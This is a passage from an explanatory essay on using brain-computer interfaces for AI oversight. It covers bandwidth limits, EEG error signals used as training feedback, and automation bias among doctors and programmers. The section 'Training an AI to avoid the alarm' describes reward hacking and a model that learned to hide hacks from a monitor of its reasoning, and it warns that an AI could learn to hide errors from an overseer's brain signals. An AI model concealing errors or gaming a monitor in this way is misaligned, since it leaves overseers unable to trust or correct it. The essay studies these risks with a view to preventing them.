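An overseer also uses very little of the output capacity that people already have. Suppose a programmer reviews a change for 30 minutes and then approves or rejects it, a choice that carries at most one bit. If she adds a 100-word explanation, the total is around 600 bits, or a third of a bit per second. That is about 3% of Zheng and Meister's estimate of the human limit, and an even smaller share if the true limit is higher, so output is not what slows her down.

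The number of bits in a choice doesn't measure how much thought it needs. Bergey and DeDeo use the example of a teacher telling a student that their exam grade is an F. After a long preamble about how badly the exam went, the letter is almost perfectly predictable, so it carries little information. Yet many teachers would hesitate and double-check before saying it because a mistake would be serious. A decision to approve an AI's work can also carry little information but need careful thought.

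### Three levels of bandwidth

"Bandwidth" can refer to the device, to the signals that software can interpret, or to what the person manages to say. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, separates three levels and argues that they grow at different rates:

- **Interface capacity** is how much neural signal a device can record or stimulate.
- **Decodable neural states** are the distinctions that software can draw from those signals, such as which word a person is preparing to say.
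- **Authorized expression** is decoded content that the user has recognized and confirmed as what they mean.

Paradromics achieved more than 200 bits per second in sheep. That figure, like an electrode count, measures what a device can pick up, and engineers can raise it by improving hardware. Authorized expression also requires a person to form an intention, choose among alternatives and check the result. Jiang suggests that attention, working memory and one-at-a-time thinking limit how quickly anyone can do that.

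Suppose a user takes 4 seconds to settle on an instruction, the decoder takes 2 seconds to identify it, and the user takes 1 second to confirm it. An implant with a thousand times as many electrodes might cut the decoder's 2 seconds to almost nothing. Each instruction would then take about 5 seconds instead of 7, so the user could send about 1.4 times as many. A further thousandfold increase would add almost nothing. These times are invented, but whenever the time the user needs for each instruction stays fixed, it limits the gain from faster decoding in the same way.

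Better recording also picks up more brain activity that the user does not mean to communicate. According to Jiang, the brain may activate a word that is only one of several candidates, or prepare an action and then cancel it. A programmer might silently read the word "approve" in a comment without approving anything. The more of this activity a decoder can detect, the more important it is for the user to confirm what she meant.

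Jiang accepts that larger interfaces can bypass damaged nerves, make decoding more accurate and reduce the number of selections a user has to make. But these gains shrink once the device is no longer the slowest part of the process. The implant trials show that a device makes an enormous difference to someone who can barely speak, but a healthy overseer who can already talk and type has little to gain from one.

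Nobody has measured how fast a person's plans form when the body plays no part in expressing them. Jiang therefore leaves open that an internal stream of plans or meanings may be faster. Zheng and Meister's evidence makes a stream thousands of times faster seem unlikely, but the record holders in that evidence all had to move to show what they knew.

### Where the time goes in a review

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a job. If that part takes a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

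overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

In a 30-minute review, an overseer might spend 12 minutes reading, 17 minutes checking and thinking, and 1 minute entering the verdict. Entering the verdict ten times faster would save 54 seconds, making the whole review 1.03 times faster.

| What changes | Length of review | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 minutes | 1.00 |
| Output is ten times faster | 29.1 minutes | 1.03 |
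| Output is instant | 29 minutes | 1.03 |
| Reading and output are both instant | 17 minutes | 1.76 |
| Only checking and thinking are twice as fast | 21.5 minutes | 1.40 |

The division of the half hour is invented, and a defender of brain interfaces could object that the 17 minutes of checking include some communication, since the overseer has to type or click to run tests, open files and ask the agent questions. If these commands took 4 of the 17 minutes, communication would take 5 minutes in all, and making it ten times faster would make the review 1.18 times as fast.

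A faster interface could also help indirectly, because an overseer who can run a test with almost no effort may run more of them. But in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a defect had run only the compulsory check or tests that could not expose it. A faster way to issue commands would not have shown them what else to try.

Output takes up a larger share of the time in some reviews. A senior engineer who writes long objections might spend 10 minutes of a half-hour review on them. Making that part ten times faster would make the whole review 1.43 times faster, but only if she could work out what to say as fast as the implant could record it. Output may also be a large part of the total time in an emergency stop, such as the one for the factory robot.

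### Whether reading can be separated from understanding

The speedup of 1.76 depends on making reading instant, which is a much stranger idea than instant typing. Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, according to a figure Xie and Alanwar cite, so they could read around 2,850 words in 12 minutes. Code and test results take longer per word. If most of that time went on getting the text into the brain, an interface that writes to the brain might remove most of it.

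Text on a screen already gets into the brain quickly. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second, and a page of writing contains far fewer bits than that. Reading takes time because the reader has to recognize the words, work out how they fit together and connect them with what came before. If an implant sent the same page to the visual part of the brain ten times faster, the reader would still have to do all of that.

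Some evidence from conversation suggests that speakers allow for this work. Bergey and DeDeo found that people say the same word more slowly when the context makes it surprising, and often say "um," "uh" or "like" before a surprising word. Listeners tend to say "yeah" or "mhm" when the speech has become predictable, and the speaker then moves on to something newer. The two people seem to adjust the flow of information to what each can handle. However, surprise explains only a small part of the timing of speech, so this evidence is only suggestive.

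Some of the 12 minutes is probably separable. The overseer scrolls, looks for the right file and goes back to check a definition, and an interface that followed her attention might bring up the relevant lines sooner. Ordinary software with an eye tracker could do some of this too. An AI could also summarize the change so that she had less to read, with no implant, but she would then be relying on an AI to decide what she needed to see.

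To make reading instant, a device would have to give the overseer an understanding of the code without her working it out. Jiang sets aside whether anyone could write factual or abstract knowledge into a brain, and considers physical skills instead. Someone who received a pianist's pattern of brain activity would still have to practice, because their hands and reflexes would be different. Understanding a program doesn't depend on hands in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show that writing knowledge into a brain is impossible. But it suggests that fitting new knowledge to what a particular person already knows would be difficult.

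Instant understanding would also create a problem for oversight. When the programmer reads the code, she can notice that an explanation doesn't match it. If a device left her believing that the code handled refunds, she would have to find out where the belief came from, and she would still have to read the code to check it.

### What it would take to speed up thinking

Checking and thinking take up more than half of the example review, so improving them would help most. mdserruya calls the belief that more channels will make people more capable the "bandwidth fallacy," and points out in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* that bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours and take in and send out information at similar rates. The difference is in how their brains are organized, so even a perfect implant would not make a bonobo think like a human.

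The comparison shows that good input and output are not sufficient for human thought, but improving them might still help. Pencil and paper don't change how the brain is organized, yet they let people do calculations they couldn't do in their heads, because the paper holds the intermediate results. An implant connected to a computer might serve as a faster notebook. The gain would depend on how much of an overseer's thinking is storing and looking up information rather than deciding what the results mean.

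To speed up decisions, an interface would need to change how the brain processes information after it arrives. It might let a person hold more facts in mind at once, or follow two lines of reasoning in parallel. mdserruya thinks real enhancement would require an additional substrate with brain-like circuits that develops alongside the person's own brain. No current trial is attempting anything like this.

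Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, doubts that engineering can get around the limit. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, he suggests that nature has built a speed limit into conscious thought, but adds that nobody really knows why. Until the cause is known, it is too early to say that the limit is permanent, and it is hard to design a device to remove it.

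### An overseer who gets faster only once

Even a successful device might not help for long. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav objects that an interface would improve human performance by a constant factor while AI keeps improving. An overseer who became twice as fast would lose the gain once the AI doubled its speed.

The figures from He and colleagues give a rough idea of how soon that could happen. Code output at their company grew 3.1 times in about 13 and a half months, doubling roughly every eight months. At that pace, growth in output would offset a 1.76-fold speedup in about seven months and a 1.03-fold speedup in 11 days. Few companies will have seen output grow that fast, and part of the growth may have come from more developers, so these times are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

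The argument is right about how long an overseer could keep up, but "loses the gain" is too strong. Suppose an overseer can review 20% of an AI's output. If the output doubles, her share falls to 10%, but if an implant has also doubled her speed, her share stays at 20%. Her share falls with each further doubling of output, though it remains twice what it would be without the implant. Whether this advantage is worth having depends on what she needs to review.

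An overseer who wants to estimate how often an AI makes mistakes may only need to check a random sample of its changes, however fast the AI works. A sample of 400 gives the error rate to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, whether the AI has made 10,000 changes or 10 million. This works only if she can recognize errors when she sees them and the AI can't tell which changes she will check.

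Sampling works badly when a single failure would be a disaster. If one change among 10,000 would destroy a company's records, a random sample of 400 has a 4% chance of including it. An overseer who doubled her speed and reviewed 800 would raise the chance to 8%. She would do much better if she could pick out the few hundred changes that touch important records and review them all. He et al. make the related recommendation that organizations decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer look at.

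An organization can also make the AI wait. If no change takes effect until a person approves it, the AI cannot get ahead of the overseer, however much faster it becomes. But waiting slows the work, and under pressure to produce, the company that He and colleagues studied had begun by 2026 to approve some changes automatically. A faster overseer would shorten the wait and might make organizations less tempted to remove the human step. This is probably the best argument for speed, but it needs a speedup much larger than 1.03.

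### Timing and opportunity cost

The interfaces that would help most are also the furthest from being built. A device that can send an overseer's verdict already exists in a medical form, but it would save less than a minute of the half-hour review. Devices that delivered understanding or sped up judgment could save far more, but nobody knows how to build them. The rankings from the January 2023 workshop also placed the most useful approaches among the slowest to develop, though they are informed opinion rather than a tested forecast.

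If output kept doubling every eight months and a device took five years to reach its first overseer, output would grow more than a hundredfold in the meantime. Growth could easily slow, and AI might speed up research on brain implants. But surgeons would also have to show that the operation was safe enough for healthy people, which requires following patients for years.

Building such a device would use money and skilled people that could improve oversight in other ways. In the example review, making reading and output instant would let one person do 1.76 times as many reviews. Hiring a second, equally skilled reviewer would double the number without surgery, and an organization could do it this year. Faster test machines or clearer reports from the agent might also save several minutes per review.

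Extra reviewers cannot always substitute for a faster interface, because few people may have the necessary expertise and two reviewers cannot make one urgent decision in half the time. Implant research also takes less away from other oversight work than it first appears, because most of it currently aims to help people with paralysis and would be worth doing if AI did not exist. Other oversight work suffers when someone diverts resources from it, or puts off hiring reviewers and setting limits on AI systems, because they expect an implant to make these measures unnecessary.

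## Using an overseer's brain signals as feedback

A brain interface might improve oversight without making the overseer faster. When a programmer reads an agent's code, her brain reacts in many ways that she never puts into words. A device that recorded these reactions could give the AI's developers more feedback, or direct her back to a line that briefly struck her as odd. This is the strongest argument for using brain interfaces in oversight because it requires only reading brain signals, perhaps without surgery.

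### Three proposals for training AI

Long called proposals of this kind "alignment aid." He described three versions, most of which came from conversations with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher.

One possible use of brain recordings is as a richer approval signal. Developers already train AI systems on people's judgments of their answers, but a yes-or-no judgment carries at most one bit of information. A brain recording might also show how strongly the person approved, and whether the answer confused or disgusted them. Long did not settle whether this would be much better than asking for a rating from 1 to 10, which can carry up to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits.

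Another proposal is to train AI to imitate brain data as well as words. A language model learns to produce sentences like those people write, but it may do so using concepts no human would recognize. If it also had to reproduce some of the writer's brain activity, it might process the sentences more as the writer did. Alternatively, the model could receive the brain data as input and reproduce only the words.

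*Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared scans of human brain activity with how 14 language models process sentences, and found that models tuned to follow instructions matched the scans more closely. Some resemblance therefore appears without any training on brain data. That makes imitation more plausible, but it may also mean brain data would add less than Hubinger hopes.

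The third proposal is to learn people's values from neural data. Behavior alone is often ambiguous. If the programmer approves code quickly, she may think it is good or want to go home, and a brain recording might help tell these apart. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* includes a further suggestion, which is to have an AI describe actions it might take and treat people's neural responses as its reward.

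Value learning is the least developed of the three. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* argues that neuroscience can contribute to AI safety, but acknowledges that scientists know little about how the brain balances competing rewards. Until they know more, it will be hard to distinguish values from passing moods in a recording.

### Correcting a robot with error signals

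Most of the relevant experiments use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices a mistake, whether their own or someone else's, EEG usually shows a characteristic wave, called an error-related potential, within half a second.

In 2017, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used this response to correct a robot called Baxter (*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*). A participant wearing a 48-electrode cap faced the robot, with one object on the left and one on the right. A light showed the participant which object was correct, and Baxter moved its arm toward one of them. Software then reduced less than a second of EEG to a single bit, error or no error. If it detected an error, Baxter switched to the other object. Twelve people with no training for the task took part. Only five of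 them controlled the robot live, and the analysis leaves out one of those five, who was meditating.

The experiment showed that a person can correct a machine without pressing a button or learning a special mental technique. But the task was much easier than reviewing an AI's work. The light had just shown participants the right answer, whereas the programmer has to work out what the billing code should do.

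Timing was also easier with Baxter. The robot's arm rested on a switch that recorded exactly when it started to move, so the software could look for a response at the right time. But the programmer could notice the missing refunds at any point in half an hour. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023) warns that searching for error signals continuously often produces many false positives. If software tested once per second during a 30-minute review, it would make 1,800 decisions, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 18 false alarms. An eye tracker might help by showing when she first looked at each line.

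### Training AI on brain signals

More recent work uses the same response to train machines. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), a simulated robot arm learned to move a can to a goal without hitting the objects around it. A decoder estimated the probability that an observer would perceive an error, and the arm earned a reward of one minus that probability. It also earned rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

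In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. It never succeeded without the brain signal, and it succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed, hand-designed reward. The decoders were right 70% to 90% of the time for most participants, so an AI can evidently learn from a noisy signal.

However, Kim and colleagues replayed EEG from 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes in an earlier experiment. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so the result shows that an AI could learn from error signals if people produced them at the right moments, but not that people would do so.

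*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) varied how much the brain signal counted toward a robot's reward. The robot's success rate was 22% without the signal, 37% at the best of five weightings and 14% at the heaviest. These figures are rough because results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that giving the signal too much weight can make the robot perform worse.

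*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to generative AI. Ten healthy people each judged 130 images that an AI had made from written descriptions. The best decoder used their EEG to classify them as satisfied or dissatisfied with each image, and it was right 80.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then put the decoder in a loop with the image generator. If the decoder estimated that the viewer was dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the description and the generator made a new image.

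With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92% after the loop. One description specified seven ice cubes and three coins, and the first image had the wrong numbers but a later one had the right ones. The language model chose what to change by itself, and the brain signal only determined whether it should try again. Zhang and colleagues compared the final images with the first ones, so some of the improvement may have come from having more attempts. A fairer test would give the generator the same number of rewrites without EEG.

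The loop also left the image generator unchanged, so it would make the same first attempt for the next person. Using such signals to train lasting changes into a model's behavior would be a bigger step. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) describes itself as preparation for that step. It links an AI agent's performance to changes in an observer's brain that a light-based scanner can measure.

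### Sorting images, combining votes and detecting lapses

Brain signals can also help people decide what to examine, even when the signals aren't used to train an AI. The clearest example is rapid image triage, which researchers have worked on since at least 2006. A person looks for something specific in a fast stream of pictures. When the target appears, EEG usually shows a wave called the P300, which peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds later. Software then flags the picture for a closer look.

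In *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 71 people as they looked for planes in satellite images, cars in drone images or people in street scenes. The images appeared at ten per second, and about 4% contained a target. Each person looking for planes viewed around 14,000 images, which takes about 23 minutes at that speed. In *EEGFaceSem* (2026), participants saw each image for half a second and noted matches mentally. Their average brain response still differed between matches and other images, although the difference is harder to detect in a single response than in an average.

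An overseer could use this method to search thousands of AI-generated pictures for obvious faults. It would be of little use for checking code, because nobody can tell in a tenth of a second whether a program subtracts refunds.

Brain signals might also help several overseers reach a joint decision. Suppose two reviewers, each with a 60% chance of being right, want to approve a change, and a third, with a 90% chance, wants to reject it. A simple majority would approve. But if the reviewers judge independently, and approval and rejection are equally likely to be right beforehand, the best rule weights each vote by ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the reviewer's chance of being right. The two approvals together weigh 0.81 and the rejection weighs 2.20, so the group should reject.

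The difficulty is estimating *p*. In experiments from 2017, Davide Valeriani, Caterina Cinel and Riccardo Poli estimated people's confidence from their EEG and response times as they searched pictures for a target. Groups made better decisions when votes were weighted by these estimates than when they were weighted equally or by members' own confidence ratings. When members could communicate, they made more errors, and their confidence ratings no longer indicated who was right. This supports keeping reviewers' judgments separate at first, which doesn't require a brain interface.

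Most participants in the coding experiment who missed a defect were still confident in their code, so their confidence ratings were a poor guide to these errors. A neural measure would help in such cases only if it revealed doubts that the ratings didn't, and no one has tested this with code review.

Attention monitoring has the more modest aim of detecting when an overseer has stopped concentrating. It could help the supervisor of the self-driving cars by suggesting a break or bringing in a colleague. *AI as IA* describes EEG headbands that some Chinese schools have tried for monitoring students, but notes that critics doubt such devices are reliable. Even an accurate headband might not show whether a person was concentrating on work or on a phone, which a gaze-tracking camera could show better. People may also concentrate harder just because they know someone is monitoring them, so a headband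 could improve attention even if its readings were useless. However, this monitoring would also give employers access to brain data.

### Why most alarms would be false

When errors are rare, even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong, and a detector reading the overseer's brain signals flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 outputs, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 of the 950 correct ones. Only 40 of the 230 flags, or about 17%, mark an error.

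Bayes' rule shows where this number comes from:

odds that a flagged output is wrong = (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 4 to 19

The flag makes the odds of an error four times higher, but they started at only 1 to 19.

Acting on every flag automatically would therefore be a mistake. In the live sessions, Baxter chose the wrong object 30% of the time. Switching its choice at every flag from a detector with the rates above would have raised its accuracy from 70% to 80%. But if Baxter had already been right 95% of the time, the same policy would have lowered its accuracy to 80%. As an AI improves, the detector has to be more accurate to avoid making the AI's choices worse.

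A second check can remove many of the false alarms. The table shows the effect of keeping only the flags that a second check confirms, compared with making the first detector stricter.

| Method | Flags per 1,000 outputs | Real errors flagged, out of 50 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 230 | 40 | 17% |
| The same detector with a stricter threshold | 37 | 18 | 48% |
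| A second check, equally accurate and fully independent | 70 | 32 | 46% |
| A second check that always repeats 100 of the 190 false alarms | 150 | 32 | 21% |

The figures for the stricter threshold assume the same sensitivity, or *d′*, as the original detector but a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its flags are about as trustworthy as those confirmed by an independent second check, but it catches far fewer errors. The last row shows why the second check needs to be independent. If the programmer's brain reacts to an unfamiliar style of code every time she sees it, measuring her reaction again will mostly repeat the false alarm.

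Salazar-Gomez and colleagues found that when the software misread a participant and Baxter did the wrong thing as a result, the participant's brain often produced another error response, which was easier to detect than the first. This signal could serve as a second check, though they studied it in recordings and did not yet use it to control the robot. An oversight system could similarly show the overseer each flag and measure whether her brain reacted to it as a mistake. This would help when the software had misread her, but not when she was wrong about the AI's work.

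The most useful second check is probably for the overseer to examine the flagged outputs carefully. Even if only 17% of them contain errors, that is about 3.5 times the rate among outputs chosen at random. If she needed 10 seconds to examine an AI-generated picture carefully, examining all 1,000 would take almost three hours. Viewing them all at ten per second and then examining the 230 flagged ones would take about 40 minutes, though she would never examine 10 of the 50 faulty pictures. The time saved depends on her brain being able to react to each output at a glance. If she had to read each piece of code for half an hour before her brain could react, she would already have done most of the work of checking it.

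### Noticing an error, judging it and decoding the reaction

An overseer's brain can't signal an error that she doesn't notice at some level. In most of the 43 misses in the coding experiment, participants never obtained evidence that would have exposed the defect, so their brains had nothing to react to. They misread evidence on the screen in only five of the misses, or about 12%.

A device that detects error-related potentials might have helped in those five cases. According to Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, these signals can occur even when a person recognizes a mistake only unconsciously. If they occur when people misread test results, an alert could prompt those people to look again. But the largest group of failures would remain, and better tests would do more to prevent them.

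A first reaction can also differ from a considered judgment. Zhang and colleagues had participants rate each image twice in a row and dropped the trials in which the two ratings disagreed, because they expected mixed reactions to produce unclear signals. This is a sensible way to train a decoder, but the 80.7% accuracy therefore applies to cases where people had made up their minds. An overseer often begins a review without a settled opinion. The programmer might feel uneasy about an unfamiliar function until she reads its documentation, or feel comfortable with tidy billing code until she tests a refund. An AI that learned from her first reactions would learn to avoid a good function and to write faulty billing code.

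Developers could wait for the overseer's final verdict and use only the reactions that agreed with it. That would remove many mistakes, but most of the information would then come from the verdict. Her reactions might still show which part of the work led to it.

The hardest problem may be inferring a person's judgment from a signal. An error-related potential indicates that something went against expectations, so a clever solution that the programmer had not thought of might produce the same response as a fault. A P300 indicates that she has found what she was looking for, which could be good or bad. The inference can also fail when the task changes. Li and colleagues report that earlier decoders became much less accurate when they were trained on one kind of target, such as planes, and tested on another, such as cars.

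To help with new targets, Li and colleagues added an AI model that compares each picture with a written description of the target. This is reasonable for finding cars, but in oversight it would mean that a flag partly reflected an AI's assessment of the work. If that AI resembled the one under review, both might miss the same faults, and the overseer's feedback would be less independent than one would expect from a brain recording.

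Developers usually learn what a brain signal means by asking people. Zhang and colleagues trained their decoder on participants' button presses, so it learned to predict which button they would press. That is valuable for someone who can't press a button, but most overseers can. Brain data would add more if it revealed reactions that people can't report, but the decoder would then have no reports to learn from, and developers would need another way to check its accuracy. They could test whether the signal predicted errors found later, which would work for faulty code but not for questions of value that have no correct answer.

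### Training an AI to avoid the alarm

If developers reward an AI for not triggering an overseer's error signals, the AI may learn to hide its errors instead of correcting them. Google has seen a similar effect with another signal, the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer. Developers can read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. To estimate how training pressure affects this reasoning, Google analyzed a run in which the training process could see it.

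Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the model's use of hacking-related words fell by 61% during training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This was a small run that did not contribute to any product, but the comparison is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention hacking less.

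Brain signals could become misleading in the same way. Suppose 50 of an AI's 1,000 outputs are wrong and the overseer's brain reacts to 40 of them. Training could eliminate those reactions by correcting the 40 errors, which would leave 10, or by making all 50 errors hard to notice. The brain recordings would look equally good in both cases.

Google's model could change its written reasoning directly, but if an interface only reads from an overseer's brain, an AI can affect her reactions only through the work it shows her. This limit makes errors harder to hide, though confident comments and familiar formatting might be enough to make faulty code look normal. An AI that received her signals during the review could also use them to learn what persuades her.

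Google's comparison run suggests that, as a safeguard, developers could use brain signals to choose what the overseer reviews but keep them out of the AI's training. Even then, if they always released the version of the AI that caused the fewest reactions, they would gradually favor hidden errors. To find out whether errors were becoming rarer, they would need a measure that did not depend on her reactions, such as thorough testing of a random sample of the AI's work.

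## Automation bias and the effect of faster review

An overseer who reviews more of an AI's work each day may also accept it more readily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss problems it doesn't flag, even when other evidence shows the machine is wrong. It affects experts as well as novices, and some experiments have found that it increases when people are in a hurry.

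No study has measured automation bias through an implant used for review. Most of the evidence comes from doctors working at ordinary screens.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what goes unflagged

Suppose the coding agent reports that its billing code handles refunds, and the programmer approves the code even though her own test shows that it doesn't. She has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice. An omission error means missing a fault that the machine also failed to flag. She would make one if the automatic checks passed despite the fault and she looked no further.

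The idea of automation bias comes from research on cockpits. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 student volunteers in a flight simulator, some with and some without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. Aviation Today (2000) reports that students with the aid had far lower response rates than those who relied on the instruments alone.

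Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also tested whether training or a second person would help. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because a warning to check the computer's advice doesn't help when the computer gives no advice. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A second reviewer for the billing code might therefore add little if both reviewers waited for the same alarm.

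In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), cites their review for the point that blind trust often replaces an active search for information. Most of the misses in the coding experiment fit that description.

In that experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified visible faults, which a failed check and a comment pointed out. These warnings also seemed to make participants more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but an agent that is usually right would give an overseer many correct results between failures.

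### How often people follow wrong advice

Much of the recent research has involved doctors, because researchers can give them wrong advice about cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

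Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that flawed advice is much worse than good advice, even for trained users. It doesn't isolate automation bias, because it had no group without AI. A doctor who spotted and ignored a bad recommendation would still have lacked the help that good recommendations gave the other group.

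Recording the doctor's own answer first avoids this problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times, or 65%.

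Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and a physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in the sources. Still, an overseer faces a similar situation whenever an agent presents its work with test results and citations that look like proof.

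Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product would hopefully be wrong less than 30% of the time, though reviewers might find it harder to stay alert for rarer errors.

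Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, and then to do it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The experts gave up a correct first estimate because of wrong AI advice about 7% of the time, which is in line with the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. This is much lower than the 35% that Chanda and colleagues found among physicians, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 35% counts only cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong.

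There is less evidence about programmers. Besides the experiment with hidden defects, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code using reviews written by a language model. They found more minor problems, but they didn't find additional serious ones or save time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention, which could lead to omission errors because reviewers would spend less time on the lines the AI didn't mention.

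### When people reject good advice

People also ignore correct advice from machines. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians did not adopt the AI's correct answer in 36% of the cases where their own was wrong. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

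Both mistakes help to explain why humans working with AI do worse, on average, than whichever of the two is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found a difference of a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). According to MIT Sloan, combinations did better where humans alone outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content.

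The comparison is with the better of the two, so people may still have done better with AI than alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent meta-analysis of doctors who used such models, again found that the combination did not always beat the AI alone. It also found no overall time saving, but only three studies had measured that.

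A human overseer is there partly to catch the rare case in which an AI is badly wrong or is pursuing something its principal doesn't want. A company can learn little about such cases from the AI's average accuracy on routine decisions. Removing the overseer because the AI is more accurate would make sense only if every error were equally serious and the AI's goals were beyond doubt.

Automation bias may also be weaker in some workplaces than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used it, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, though they may have occasionally copied a mistake from it.

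The best case for combining people and AI depends on them making different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of humans and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AI systems, because some of their errors canceled out. An overseer who defers to the AI loses this advantage.

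### Loss of skill

People who rely on a machine for a long time may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centers in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Researchers compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction.

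The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* gives the counts as 226 of 795 examinations before and 145 of 648 after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decline, so the true effect could be small or very large.

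The study was observational, and something else, such as the doctors' workload, could have changed between the two periods. The data also end in March 2022, only a few months after the AI was introduced, which is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had come to expect a prompt. Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a later colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a "reassuring signal."

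Either explanation of the Polish result would be a problem for oversight. If a brain interface came with software that highlighted suspicious lines of code, the programmer might search the other lines less carefully for faults. An employer could watch for this by giving her some reviews without highlighting and comparing her catch rates over time.

### What happens under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), reports an experiment on how people use AI advice when hurried. Participants followed a set of rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation from the start, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Some also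 had a countdown clock on the screen.

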